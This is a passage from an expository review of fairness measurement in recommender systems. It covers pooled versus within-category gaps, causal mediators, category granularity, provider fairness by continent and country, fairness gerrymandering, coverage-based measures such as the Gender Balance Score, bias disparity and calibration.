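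They tested the weighted estimate on a simulated recommender in which they knew the true per-user gap. They gave the ranker a fixed bias towards one group's items, then varied how noisy its scores were for users who liked that group and how similar the group's items were to one another, which affects competition. Over 160 simulations, the pooled gap differed from the true per-user gap by 4.0 percentage points on average, and the weighted estimate differed by 0.9 points. This was a favourable test because the weighting model used the same user data that determined which items were relevant, whereas real services have only rougher descriptions of their users.

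Prost and colleagues then applied the method to a real recommender, which they don't name. They used random experiments to find items that people clicked on and were satisfied with, and estimated each item's exposure from the position it would have had without the experiment. In the pooled comparison, relevant items from one group of providers got less exposure than those from the other. When they weighted the comparison for characteristics such as users' past behaviour, the same group's items got more. This shows that the two measures can give opposite results in a real system, but the researchers withhold the absolute figures as sensitive, so readers can't judge how much the reversal mattered to the providers.

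### Which comparison answers which question

The per-user gap better shows whether the ranker favours one group when both have something the user wants, but the pooled gap is closer to what a creator experiences. A musician whose listeners are mostly casual users whom the system serves badly loses exposure, even if other musicians lose just as much with the same listeners.

The right response to a gap also depends on its cause. If the ranker pushes one group's items down within lists, the service should change how it scores those items. If the gap comes from poor recommendations for casual users, improving those recommendations would address the cause, whereas boosting the group's items everywhere could create a new bias in lists that were fair. If the gap comes from competition, there may be nothing to fix.

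On a job board, the pooled comparison shows whether the board serves women and men equally well overall. The comparison within categories shows whether it serves women and men who are looking for the same kind of work, such as managerial work, equally well. An evaluator should normally report both, because a board could treat women and men equally within each category while serving everyone badly in the categories that women use most.

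### When unfair treatment decides the category

The Berkeley analysis treats department choice as a *mediator*, a step on the path by which gender affects admission. Comparing women and men within departments blocks that path and is supposed to leave only gender's direct effect on the decision. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a paper on the limits of fairness requirements, argues that this kind of comparison is appropriate when the mediator is legitimate.

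Unfair treatment may itself affect who ends up in a category. Suppose a job board has 100 women and 100 men, and 40 of each would like managerial work. An earlier system showed women few managerial jobs, so only 10 women have any record of interest in them, compared with all 40 interested men. The new recommender shows managerial jobs to half the people with such a record, which is 5 women and 20 men. Treatment within the category is equal, but the recommender reaches 50% of the men who want managerial work and only 12.5% of the women who do. The pooled comparison reveals the problem, because 5% of all women are shown managerial jobs, compared with 20% of all men.

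A similar question arose in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where an employer required a high-school diploma for its better-paid jobs. Comparing only Black and white workers with diplomas would have hidden the rule's effect, since fewer Black workers had one. The US Supreme Court treated the requirement as part of the discrimination because the company couldn't show that the jobs needed it.

Comparing within categories is arguably correct whenever the category reflects something people may reasonably choose. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *resolving variable* for a factor that the protected attribute influences in a way "that we accept as non-discriminatory". If women simply like romances more than men do, genre is a resolving variable, and it would be odd to call a service unfair for recommending more romances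 to women. Bickel and colleagues also had a practical reason for separating the stages. They thought that upbringing and schooling had "shunted" women towards crowded fields, partly by giving them less training in mathematics. If so, pressing the admissions committees to change would not have addressed the cause.

This reply is sound but incomplete, because someone still has to decide whether the category is acceptable, and the data alone can't settle that. Kilbertus and colleagues go further, proving that even when everyone agrees on which variables are resolving, two different causal models can produce identical data, with discrimination in only one. Their proof relies on causal effects that offset each other exactly, which they argue happens naturally when people design predictors.

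Comparing within departments can also mislead, even if department choice is entirely legitimate. The statistician William Kruskal pointed out to Bickel that some other factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Suppose a department admits 80% of well-prepared men and 40% of other men, but only 60% of well-prepared women and 20% of other women. Half of the men who apply are well prepared. Women expect a cold reception, so only well-prepared women apply. The department admits 60% of each sex and looks fair, although every woman's chances are 20 points lower than those of a man with the same preparation. Bickel and colleagues had assumed equal qualifications within each field, and acknowledged that this was not strictly true.

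Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, reanalysed the six largest departments while allowing for any hidden factor of this kind. If gender has no direct effect on admission, two shares must add up to no more than 1 in each department. The first is the share of all men who applied there and were admitted, or the same share of all women, whichever is larger. The second is calculated the same way for those who applied there and were rejected. The Berkeley data easily satisfied this condition, and Bhadane and colleagues conclude that fairness is "undecidable" from these figures, because explanations with and without discrimination both fit.

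Their conclusion is more cautious than the usual account of Berkeley, but the test could not have found discrimination in this data. Department C received 32% of the women's applications and 12% of the men's, the highest combined figure of the six, so no department's sum could exceed 0.44. The test would have found no discrimination even if every department had accepted all the men and rejected all the women. If a test allows hidden factors of any strength, those factors can account for almost any result when people spread themselves over many categories. To reach a firmer conclusion, an evaluator has to measure the likely hidden factors, such as qualifications, or argue that they are too weak to matter.

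There is more reason to distrust the category in a recommender than there was at Berkeley. An admissions committee has little influence over what its applicants studied at school, but a recommender helps create the record from which it later infers what people want. The company that runs it can reduce this problem by showing managerial jobs to a random sample of women and men and recording who responds. The responses then no longer depend only on the recommender's past selections, though they may still reflect expectations that people formed elsewhere.

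## Choosing the categories and groups to compare

An evaluator has to decide which people and which items to compare before measuring any gaps. These choices can change the result as much as the recommender does, so it is best to make them before seeing any scores.

### Whose interests, and which categories

On a book service, a question about gender could concern readers or authors. Comparing how well the service recommends books to women and men is a user-side question. *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation* (2018) addresses an item-side question by comparing the gender balance of authors in people's recommendations with the balance in their reading. The survey *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) reports that users of the review site GoodReads tend to give higher ratings to authors of their own gender, so serving women readers badly could also lose women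 authors some readers. But a service can still do well on one question and badly on the other.

Most participants in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) focused on job seekers, but some also wanted fairness between companies. The study suggests comparing how many candidates companies of different sizes contact, which a breakdown by women and men would not show.

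Evaluators should choose categories where a recommendation can help or harm someone. *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering* (Islam, Keya and colleagues, 2020) uses the term *sensitive items* for recommendations such as jobs, academic concentrations and courses of study. Pay bands are a good example because they have an obvious order. Most people would prefer the better-paid of two similar jobs, so if men are shown more jobs in the highest band than women, the evaluator knows that women are worse off without knowing anyone's tastes. Film genres have no such order. A list with more romances is neither better nor worse in itself, so a difference in how many romances each group is shown matters mainly when it doesn't match what people want.

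Job types fall in between. Managerial jobs tend to pay more, but many people don't want to manage. Job types can also hide differences in pay, for example if a job board shows junior manager jobs to women and director jobs to men. The board therefore has good reason to check both job type and pay.

*Fairness in Information Access Systems* argues that measuring the intended kind of fairness matters more than agreeing with earlier results. Using a dataset's existing labels, such as MovieLens's 18 genres, makes results easy to compare with other papers, but those labels may not fit the kind of fairness being measured.

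### How fine the categories should be

If the job platform in the earlier table had combined managerial and administrative jobs into one "office" category, women and men would each have scored 0.40 there, and the two opposite gaps would have disappeared. The "other" category, which had no gap, could likewise combine a gap of +0.05 in care work with a gap of −0.05 in construction.

When a measure adds up across categories, as utility with a shared normaliser does, the gap in a merged category is the sum of the gaps in its parts. And for any two gaps,

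|g₁ + g₂| ≤ |g₁| + |g₂|

Merging categories can therefore lower the total of the absolute gaps or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. The same recommender will usually get a better Gender Balance Score with five broad categories than with twenty narrow ones, so scores are comparable only when they use the same categories. For measures that have a separate normaliser for each category, however, merging can raise the total by creating a gap, as in the earlier recall example.

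The finest possible scheme treats every item as its own category. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* notes that some researchers require parity for individual items, while others require it only for groups of items or overall. Parity for each item is usually too strict, because nobody loses much if women see one good thriller and men see another. It is more sensible to group items that people would accept in place of one another. Someone looking for work as a sales manager may be equally happy with an account manager job, so the two can share a category. Administrative jobs need a separate category from management jobs, because more administrative vacancies don't compensate someone who wants to be a manager. Where the grouping is unclear, the evaluator can report both a broad and a narrow scheme, though narrow categories have fewer users and noisier results.

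### Items with several labels

Many films have more than one genre, and the evaluator has to decide how to count them. Suppose a woman's list of ten films has four romances and six romantic action films, and a man's has seven romances and three action films. The share of romance in each list depends on the rule:

| Treatment of romantic action films | Woman | Man | Gap (woman − man) |
|---|---|---|---|
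| Split equally between the two genres | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Count in full under both genres | 100% | 70% | +30 points |
| Remove from the lists | 100% | 70% | +30 points |
| Treat as a separate genre | 40% | 70% | −30 points |

Kheya and colleagues split each film equally among its genres, so the shares add up to 100%, but equal weights are arbitrary. A film labeled romance, action, adventure and comedy counts as only a quarter romance, even if the love story is most of the plot. Each genre's share also depends on how many labels someone chose to give the film.

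Counting a film in full under each of its genres makes sense if people who want a romance are just as happy with a romantic action film. The genre shares can then add up to more than 100%. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021) allows categories to overlap in this way.

Taturyan and colleagues avoid overlap by keeping only films in exactly one of their six genres. This simplifies the arithmetic, but the results cover only about a third of the catalogue, partly because many films belonged to none of the six. If a recommender handles science fiction horror films badly for women, this evaluation can't detect it. Treating each combination of genres as a separate genre also avoids overlap and keeps every film, but it creates many small categories.

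### Grouping providers by continent or country

Groups that are too broad can also undermine attempts to make a recommender fairer. In *Provider Fairness Across Continents in Collaborative Recommender Systems*, Gómez, Boratto and Salamó (2022) added each film's continent of production to MovieLens-1M. They aimed to match each continent's share of recommendations to its share of ratings in the training data. Meeting this target would stop the recommender from adding to the existing imbalance in what people watch, but would not correct that imbalance.

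They had previously developed a method that divided films into two groups, American and all others. It started with 150 candidate films per user, of which the user would see 20. It then swapped films between the visible and hidden parts of the lists until the two groups reached their targets, choosing the swaps that cost the least predicted relevance. The 2022 version does the same with a separate target for each continent. These are the results for ItemKNN, an algorithm that recommends films similar to those a user already liked. The last three columns show each continent's share of recommendations minus its share of ratings, in percentage points:

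| Continent | Share of ratings | Original | Two groups | Six continents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 76.59% | +11.17 | +1.80 | +1.85 |
| Europe | 19.46% | −7.65 | +0.83 | +0.02 |
| Asia | 2.34% | −2.34 | −2.30 | −1.84 |
| Oceania | 1.28% | −1.21 | −0.88 | 0.00 |
| Africa | 0.28% | +0.06 | +0.59 | 0.00 |
| South America | 0.03% | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

The original algorithm recommended essentially no Asian films. The two-group method gave films from outside the United States a much larger share of recommendations, but nearly all of the increase went to European films, which exceeded their target, while Asia's share rose only to 0.04%. This is probably because European films had far more ratings, which made them the easiest to promote.

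Separate targets solved the problem for Europe, Oceania and Africa. Gómez and colleagues describe the remaining disparities as almost zero, but Asia still received only about a fifth of its target, a shortfall of 1.84 points that is small only relative to North America's share. The method can promote only films already among a user's 150 candidates, and there were probably too few Asian ones.

The original lists from a different algorithm, BiasedMF, contained too few North American films. The two-group method almost corrected this but left Asia 4.7 points above its target and Europe 3.2 points below. Separate targets brought every continent to within 0.01 points of its target.

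The new method counts a film made in more than one continent in full for each continent. Gómez and colleagues also tested an older method that gives a bonus to continents not yet in a user's list, and it left larger disparities. They think this is partly because it favours co-productions, which add recommendations for an under-recommended continent but also for its partner, even if the partner is already over-recommended.

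Continents are themselves broad groups. In *Bringing Equity to Coarse and Fine-Grained Provider Groups in Recommender Systems*, Gómez, Contreras and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis by country. Their film data covers 62 countries, but eight account for about 90% of the ratings, and the other 54 average roughly 0.2% each. One place in a list of ten is 10% of that list, so a service can give each country its share only across thousands of users, not within every list.

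Their method, CONFIGRE, starts with 1,000 candidates per user and sorts them by country and by continent. It fills the list of ten in three phases:

1. It takes films from the least represented countries first, as long as no country exceeds its share.
2. If places remain, it ignores the limits on countries but keeps those on continents.
3. It fills any remaining places with the films that have the highest predicted relevance.

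The researchers added up the absolute differences between each country's share of recommendations and its share of ratings. The number of countries that appeared in the recommendations is in brackets:

| Algorithm | Original | Adjusted by continent | CONFIGRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPR | 47.4% (5) | 54.7% (17) | 16.6% (44) |
| SVD | 63.9% (4) | 50.4% (7) | 18.9% (42) |
| UserKNN | 41.9% (14) | 46.1% (21) | 15.0% (43) |
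| ItemKNN | 36.9% (35) | 35.4% (42) | 5.3% (61) |

Adjusting by continent increased the disparity between countries for two of the four algorithms. This isn't a clean test of whether continents are too broad, because the total disparity between continents hardly changed for BPR and rose for the other three. CONFIGRE did better at both the country and continent levels.

The total can be low even when the recommendations leave out many countries. On a dataset of songs from 54 countries, CONFIGRE reduced BPR's total from 57.5% to 6.2%, but only 16 countries appeared in the recommendations. The other 38 had such small shares that leaving them out barely affected the total.

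### Fairness gerrymandering

User groups can be too broad in the same way. Suppose a population is split evenly by race and gender, and a job board shows managerial jobs to all Black men and all white women but to nobody else. Half of the women, half of the men, half of the Black users and half of the white users see these jobs. The board looks fair by gender and by race because the differences between subgroups cancel out within this job category, yet no Black woman or white man sees a managerial job. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) use this pattern in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* to illustrate what they call *fairness gerrymandering*, which can happen deliberately or by accident.

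Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that, in later experiments, common methods for making classifiers fairer often satisfied the test for each attribute separately but still treated combinations of attributes unequally.

The obvious response is to check every subgroup, but some limit is necessary. Any imperfect system is unfair to the group made up of exactly those people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule on protected attributes can define, such as "Black and female". They also take size into account. A system passes if, for every subgroup,

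(subgroup's share of the population) × |subgroup's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

where γ is a tolerance that the evaluator chooses. They need this weighting because nobody can estimate the rate for a tiny group accurately, but it dilutes small subgroups just as averaging dilutes small categories. A subgroup with 2% of the population and a difference of 0.30 counts no more than one with 30% of the population and a difference of 0.02.

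With d yes-or-no attributes, there are 2^d possible groups, each defined by a set of attributes its members have. Eight attributes give 256 groups, which a computer can check one by one, but thirty give more than a billion. The data needed grows only in proportion to d, so the main difficulty is computation.

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst-treated subgroup without checking them all is essentially as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when there may be no perfect rule. The two problems are linked because if a subgroup gets unusual treatment, belonging to it helps to predict the system's decision. In the job example, guessing "yes" for Black men and "no" for everyone else is right 75% of the time, while guessing from race or gender alone is right only 50%. Conversely, if a rule based on protected attributes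 predicts the decisions well, the people it picks out are a subgroup with unusual treatment. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can solve either problem for every dataset, even for simple combinations of attributes.

That result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often do well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used fast regressions to search for badly treated subgroups in a dataset with 18 protected attributes. An evaluator of a job board could similarly train a model to predict who sees managerial jobs from protected attributes alone. If the model predicts this well, there is a disparity to investigate, but failure is weaker evidence of fairness because the model may be too simple. In the job example, a logistic regression with separate terms for race and gender would miss the disparity, since neither attribute alone predicts who sees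 managerial jobs.

Most recommender datasets have only a few user attributes, so the number of users limits how many combinations an evaluator can check long before computing power does. Two genders, three age bands and two kinds of occupation make 12 groups, and crossing them with 18 genres makes 216 cells. An evaluator can reasonably check each attribute on its own, and then the combinations they have a particular reason to worry about.

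The survey *Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) stresses that the attributes should also suit the service. A job board may have good reason to treat people differently based on experience, so a gap between experience levels needs a different interpretation from a gap between women and men.

### Differences within a group

The result for a single cell is still an average. If women's recall on managerial jobs is 0.5, the board might have recommended half of the suitable jobs to every woman, or all of them to half the women and none to the rest.

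Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, measured how much such averages hide. They used four small language models to recommend films, jobs and musicians, and calculated each user's NDCG for a list of ten. They measured inequality in these scores with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has the same score and close to 1 when a few people have almost all of the total. For GLM-4-9B on MovieLens-1M, the index was 0.130 between the 12 groups described above but 0.705 between individual users. In all three datasets, inequality was greater within groups than between them.

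These figures show that equal group averages are a poor guide to what any one person will get. Only 37.7% of the users got a relevant film in their list. The other 62.3% scored zero, which alone puts the index at 0.62 or higher. Many of those zeros may be bad luck, given how incomplete the test data are, so the figures don't show that the model treated individuals unfairly.

Rampisela and colleagues also found that inequality between groups generally grew as they combined more attributes. Some of this growth is expected even without unfair treatment, because smaller groups have noisier averages. Their job data is an extreme case, with 523 test users in 36 groups and a median group size of seven. GLM-4-9B found a relevant job for only about 28 of these users, so at least eight groups must have scored zero.

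The same issue affects providers. *Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2020) points out that a service could raise a minority's share by promoting just one of its providers, which would be unfair to the others. The study therefore also measures the proportion of the minority's items that are recommended at all. A useful equivalent for users is the share of people in each cell who get no relevant recommendations.

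### Missing, inferred and binary attributes

These comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group. Rampisela and colleagues removed MovieLens users who hadn't given their gender, age or occupation. This is common, but it limits the results to people who chose to answer, and they may use the service differently from those who didn't. A simple check is to keep the users who didn't answer as a "not stated" group and see whether their scores differ.

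Some researchers guess gender from names, as Mansoury and colleagues did for Yelp's users. If the mistakes are unrelated to how well the recommender serves people, then

measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

where a is the share of people labelled women who are actually men, and b is the share of people labelled men who are actually women. With 10% errors in each direction, a true gap of 0.20 looks like 0.16. Guessing gender from what people watch would be worse. If the tool labels people as women because they watch romances, the evaluator will find a gender difference in romance whatever the truth is.

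*Interplay between Upsampling and Regularization for Provider Fairness in Recommender Systems* also guesses providers' gender from their names, and warns that the guess may not match a person's actual gender and that the method assumes there are only two. MovieLens's M or F field and the framework that Taturyan and colleagues use also assume only two genders. People who are neither women nor men have to pick one or drop out of the data, so the evaluation can't show how well the recommender serves them. With more than two groups, there is no single gap to measure. The evaluator can compare every pair of groups, or compare each group with the overall average, as Kearns and colleagues do.

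When there is no information about groups, inequality between individuals is a partial substitute. In the tests by Rampisela and colleagues, the recommender with the lowest Gini index between individuals also had the lowest between groups in all three datasets, but the complete rankings of recommenders did not match reliably. A score for individuals also can't show which group is worse off or in which category.

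## Measuring how much of each category each group is shown

The most direct way to compare women and men within a category is to measure how much of each group's recommendation lists the category takes up. An evaluator needs only the lists and the items' category labels. Kheya and colleagues define six such measures. Other researchers also compare the lists with people's past choices, because a difference between women's and men's lists may simply reflect a difference in taste.

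### Category coverage

Let s_j(c) be the share of the item in position j that belongs to category c, so a romantic action film counts as half a romance. *Category coverage* (CC) is the average share of a group's lists that the category takes up:

CC(c, G) = average over users in G of (1/K) × [s₁(c) + s₂(c) + … + s_K(c)]

If half of the women get lists that are 20% romance and the other half get lists that are 40% romance, women's coverage for romance is 0.30.

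*Relative category representation* (RCR) divides the same total by the number of items of that category in the catalogue, instead of by K. Two romances in a list score 0.02 if the catalogue has 100 romances. For any one category, RCR is coverage multiplied by a constant. The constant is larger for rare categories, so their gaps count for more when an evaluator adds up the gaps across categories. With lists of ten, a coverage gap of 0.05 becomes an RCR gap of 0.0125 in a category with 40 films and 0.00125 in a category with 400. This partly offsets the dilution of small categories, but it also gives more weight to figures that depend on few films.

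### Taking position into account

Neither measure changes if the recommender moves every romance to the bottom of the list. The other four measures depend on position. *Category discounted cumulative gain* (CDCG) uses the same kind of discount as NDCG:

CDCG(c, G) = average over users in G of (1/K) × [s₁(c)/log(2) + s₂(c)/log(3) + … + s_K(c)/log(K + 1)]

*Category mean reciprocal rank* (CMRR) replaces log(j + 1) with j, which discounts lower positions much more steeply. It is named after a measure that uses only the first relevant item, but it sums over every item in the category. *Category mean average precision* (CMAP) calculates the category's share of the list down to each position where the category appears, adds up these shares, and divides the total by the number of items of that category in the catalogue.

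Suppose two lists of ten each contain two films that are purely romances, and the catalogue has 100 romances:

| Measure | Romances at ranks 1 and 2 | Romances at ranks 9 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| RCR | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| CDCG (base-2 logarithm) | 0.163 | 0.059 |
| CMRR | 0.150 | 0.021 |
| CMAP | 0.020 | 0.003 |

If every woman got the first list and every man the second, the coverage gap for romance would be zero, but the CDCG gap would be 0.104. Kheya and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms would make every CDCG score 1.44 times as large, so scores from two evaluations are comparable only if both use the same base.

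The last measure, *category R-precision* (CRP), is coverage over a list as long as the number of items in the category. If the catalogue has 100 romances, CRP for romance uses the top 100 positions. The 18 genres in the MovieLens-1M data average about 190 films each, so CRP depends mostly on recommendations that few users would scroll down to.

### The Gender Balance Score

The Gender Balance Score (GBS) turns any of these six measures, M, into one number:

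GBS(M) = sum over categories of |M(c, men) − M(c, women)|

The score is easiest to interpret when M is coverage. Each film's category shares add up to 1, so each list's shares do too, and so does a group's coverage across all categories. If women's lists have more romance than men's, they must have less of something else. The positive and negative gaps therefore sum to zero, which is why the score must use absolute values.

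Suppose women's lists are 50% romance, 20% action and 30% drama, and men's are 35% romance, 40% action and 25% drama. The gaps are +0.15, −0.20 and +0.05, and their absolute values add up to a score of 0.40. To give women the same mix as men, the service would have to replace 15 points of romance and 5 points of drama with 20 points of action. So 20% of the content in women's lists would change category. This share is half the score, and is called the *total variation distance* between the two mixes. The score ranges from 0, for identical mixes, to 2, for groups whose lists have no category in common.

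The largest coverage score that Kheya and colleagues report is 0.3096, for the NeuMF model on MovieLens-1M. To match men's mix of categories, about 15% of the content of women's lists (half the score) would have to change category, or nearly 8 places in a list of 50.

The scores based on other measures look much smaller, mostly because the measures have different scales. NeuMF's score is only 0.0316 when M is CMRR, but CMRR across all categories adds up to 0.090 for a list of 50, not to 1. Dividing 0.0316 by 0.090 gives 0.35, which is slightly more than the coverage score. Women's and men's lists therefore differed somewhat more near the top, where people are most likely to look.

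### Results for ordinary recommenders

Kheya and colleagues tested five ordinary recommenders before trying to make any of them fairer. UserKNN looks for similar users and ItemKNN for similar items. MF is matrix factorisation, and NeuMF extends it with a neural network. VAE-CF uses a neural network that compresses each user's history and then reconstructs it, filling in items the user might like. The lists had 50 items. GBS here is the version based on coverage:

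| Model | 100K NDCG | 100K GBS | 1M NDCG | 1M GBS | Yelp NDCG | Yelp GBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| ItemKNN | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| MF | 0.198 | 0.029 | 0.152 | 0.178 | 0.121 | 0.036 |
| VAE-CF | 0.164 | 0.019 | 0.147 | 0.255 | 0.099 | 0.005 |
| NeuMF | 0.240 | 0.172 | 0.134 | 0.310 | 0.179 | 0.059 |

NeuMF had the largest gap on all three datasets under all six measures. The other four models ranked in the same order under every measure on MovieLens-1M, but their order varied by measure on the two smaller datasets.

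Kheya and colleagues think NeuMF has the largest gaps because it is flexible enough to learn complex patterns in people's preferences, including stereotypical ones. They explain the larger gaps on MovieLens-1M similarly, since the models there have about ten times as many ratings to learn from. Chance doesn't explain the increase, because it inflates absolute gaps more when there are fewer users. But a model with more data also learns more about what people really like, and these scores can't distinguish gaps that come from real preferences from gaps that come from stereotypes.

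Accurate models sometimes had small gaps. On MovieLens-100K, MF had the second-highest NDCG, and less than 2% of its content would have had to change category. On MovieLens-1M, NeuMF had a larger gap than MF and VAE-CF but a lower NDCG, so better ranking doesn't explain the difference in gaps.

UserKNN's results show that a small gap can be misleading. It had the best score on MovieLens-1M, at 0.020, but its NDCG was only 0.018, and about 60% of users got a list of 50 films with none they were known to want. A recommender that ignores people's tastes will recommend much the same mix to women and men, and giving everyone the same list guarantees a score of zero on all six measures.

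This problem probably came from the particular setup, not from UserKNN in general. Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019), in *Crank up the volume*, tuned a version of UserKNN on a denser part of MovieLens-1M and got an NDCG of 0.572 over the top ten, the second best of eight algorithms. Either way, evaluators should always report a measure of accuracy alongside a coverage gap.

### Bias disparity

While coverage compares women's lists with men's, *bias disparity* compares a group's lists with the same group's history. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2018) defines a group's *bias* towards a category as the category's share of the group's choices divided by the category's share of the catalogue. Bias disparity is the relative change in this figure from the history to the recommendations.

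Suppose action films are 20% of the catalogue, 30% of what men have watched and 45% of what the recommender shows them. Men's bias towards action is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 in their history and 0.45/0.20 = 2.25 in their recommendations. The bias disparity is (2.25 − 1.5)/1.5 = 0.5, so the recommender has amplified men's lean towards action by half. The catalogue share cancels out, which leaves a simpler formula:

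bias disparity = (share of recommendations − share of history) / share of history

Zero means the shares match. A negative value means the recommender has reduced the category's share, and −1 means the category is absent from the group's lists.

Because the change is relative, going from 2% to 3% of a list also counts as 0.5, though hardly anyone would notice it. The measure also gives more weight to active users in the history than in the recommendations. Suppose one woman has watched 90 films, 9 of them romances, and another has watched 10 films, 9 of them romances. Romance is 18% of their combined history. If the recommender matches each woman's taste perfectly, their lists are 10% and 90% romance, which average 50%. The bias disparity is then 1.78, even though the recommender hasn't distorted either woman's tastes. An evaluator can avoid this by calculating each person's share and then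 averaging the shares.

### When recommenders amplify a group's lean

Tsintzou and colleagues studied amplification with simulated data. They created 1,000 users in two equal groups and 1,000 items in two equal categories, with each group preferring a different category. Each user had chosen about 50 items. A UserKNN recommender then suggested ten more to each user, based on what similar users had chosen.

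When at most 60% of each group's choices were in its favourite category, the recommendations favoured that category no more than the group's past choices did. Above 60%, the skew grew sharply until the recommender suggested only items from the favourite category. This is probably because people with moderate preferences resemble users in both groups, while people with strong preferences mostly resemble users in their own group.

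When the second group had no preference, the first group's lean grew even more than when the second group had opposite tastes, and the second group's recommendations tilted towards the first group's favourite. Group size also mattered. When each group made 70% of its choices in its own favourite category, a group with 30% of the users or fewer got recommendations that leaned less towards its favourite than its history did, because the larger group's choices shifted them towards the other category.

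The researchers then let users accept some of the recommendations, about seven out of ten on average, added these to the history, and ran the recommender again. After five rounds, groups that started below 60% were less lopsided, and groups that started above 60% were more lopsided. This supports the worry that a recommender can turn a moderate difference between groups into a large one, but the result covers only one algorithm and users who choose from its recommendations.

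They also tested UserKNN on real ratings from MovieLens-1M, using 278 women and 981 men who had each rated at least 90 action or romance films. Their figures imply roughly these shares for romance, with action making up the rest:

| | Share of history | Share of recommendations | Bias disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 51% | 42% | −0.17 |
| Men | 29% | 14% | −0.51 |
| Gap (women − men) | 22 points | 28 points | |

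The recommender shifted both groups' recommendations towards action, even though the women had slightly preferred romance. Romance's share of recommendations fell more for men than for women, so the gap between the groups widened.

Men outnumbered women, and this imbalance may well have been part of the cause. When the researchers repeated the test with 278 randomly chosen men, the bias disparity for women and romance shrank from −0.17 to −0.10. They considered the overall results very similar, however, and concluded that the imbalance was not the cause.

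Lin and colleagues tested eight algorithms on nearly the same users and films. UserKNN and ItemKNN again pushed both groups towards action, while BiasedMF and SVD++ moved both groups towards an even split between action and romance. Lin and colleagues describe the even split as fairer to women, who got fewer unwanted action films. But men had watched far more action than romance, and BiasedMF and SVD++ were the two least accurate algorithms, with NDCG scores of 0.200 and 0.167, compared with 0.480 for recommending the most popular films to everyone. The even split would have received an excellent Gender Balance Score, but mainly because the algorithms were poor at finding what people wanted.

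Mansoury and colleagues tried to prevent inaccurate algorithms from looking good in this way. In their Yelp experiments, they compared bias disparity only between algorithms tuned to about the same NDCG. Among the neighbourhood methods, one that also used people's friendships on the site did best, with the lowest bias disparity in five of men's ten favourite categories and six of women's. Overall, the neighbourhood methods did better than those based on matrix factorisation, although on MovieLens they had amplified men's preferences. Mansoury and colleagues attribute the Yelp result to dense data from heavy users. The neighbourhood methods were also more accurate there, with an NDCG of about 0.074, compared with 0.023 for the others. Because the results from the two datasets conflict, an evaluator can't predict amplification from the type of algorithm and has to measure it on the data in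 question.

### Calibration

Calibration makes the same comparison for each person and then corrects the list. Harald Steck of Netflix proposed it in 2018 in *Calibrated Recommendations*. If someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a calibrated list of ten has about seven romances and three action films.

A system optimized only for accuracy can recommend ten romances instead, even if it correctly ranks films by popularity within each genre. In a large set of MovieLens ratings, Steck found that the top film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be watched as the tenth. But this person is 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 times as likely to choose a romance as an action film, so the tenth romance is still slightly more likely to be watched than the top action film (2.33/2.1 ≈ 1.11).

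To measure how far a list departs from the person's history, Steck uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Let p(g) be genre g's share of the history and q(g) its share of the list. Then

divergence = sum over genres of p(g) × log(p(g)/q̃(g)), where q̃(g) = 0.99 × q(g) + 0.01 × p(g)

The small adjustment to q avoids dividing by zero when a genre is missing from the list. With natural logarithms, the example gives:

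| List of ten | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 7 romance, 3 action | 0 |
| 6 romance, 4 action | 0.021 |
| 8 romance, 2 action | 0.028 |
| 10 romance | 1.134 |

The measure penalizes leaving out a genre entirely far more than being one film off, and it penalizes one action film too many slightly less than one too few. It is designed to protect people's minor interests. But unlike bias disparity, it is never negative, so it can't show whether the recommender amplified or weakened someone's main interest.

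Most systems calibrate a list after an ordinary recommender has scored the films. They typically start with the 100 highest-scoring candidates and add films to the list one at a time. At each step, they choose the film that gives the highest value of

(1 − λ) × total predicted relevance − λ × divergence

where λ runs from 0, which ignores calibration, to 1, which ignores relevance. Choosing one film at a time is fast but may miss the best combination. *ExCalibR* (2023) finds that an exact optimisation gives a better trade-off between the two aims.

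A calibrated list can also be the most useful one. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) considers a user who will watch only one film from the list and is in the mood for romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. Films in the other genre have no value to the user that evening, and the value of each film in the right genre follows an exponential distribution. Because only the best film in the right genre counts, each extra film in a genre adds less expected value than the one before. With this distribution, the nth romance adds 0.7/n to the list's expected value and the nth action film adds 0.3/n, in suitable units. The seventh romance and the third action film each add 0.1, and any further film adds less. The best list of ten therefore has seven romances and three action films, as calibration requires. The result depends on the assumed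 distribution, but it shows why counting hits, as precision does, can undervalue variety.

A long history can also be a poor guide to what someone wants now. *Beyond Static Calibration* (Lin, Mansoury and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reader who spent seven years on spy thrillers, then switched to historical novels and later to science fiction. A list that matched all ten years would look well calibrated but be full of thrillers. Steck's method can reduce this problem by giving recent choices more weight.

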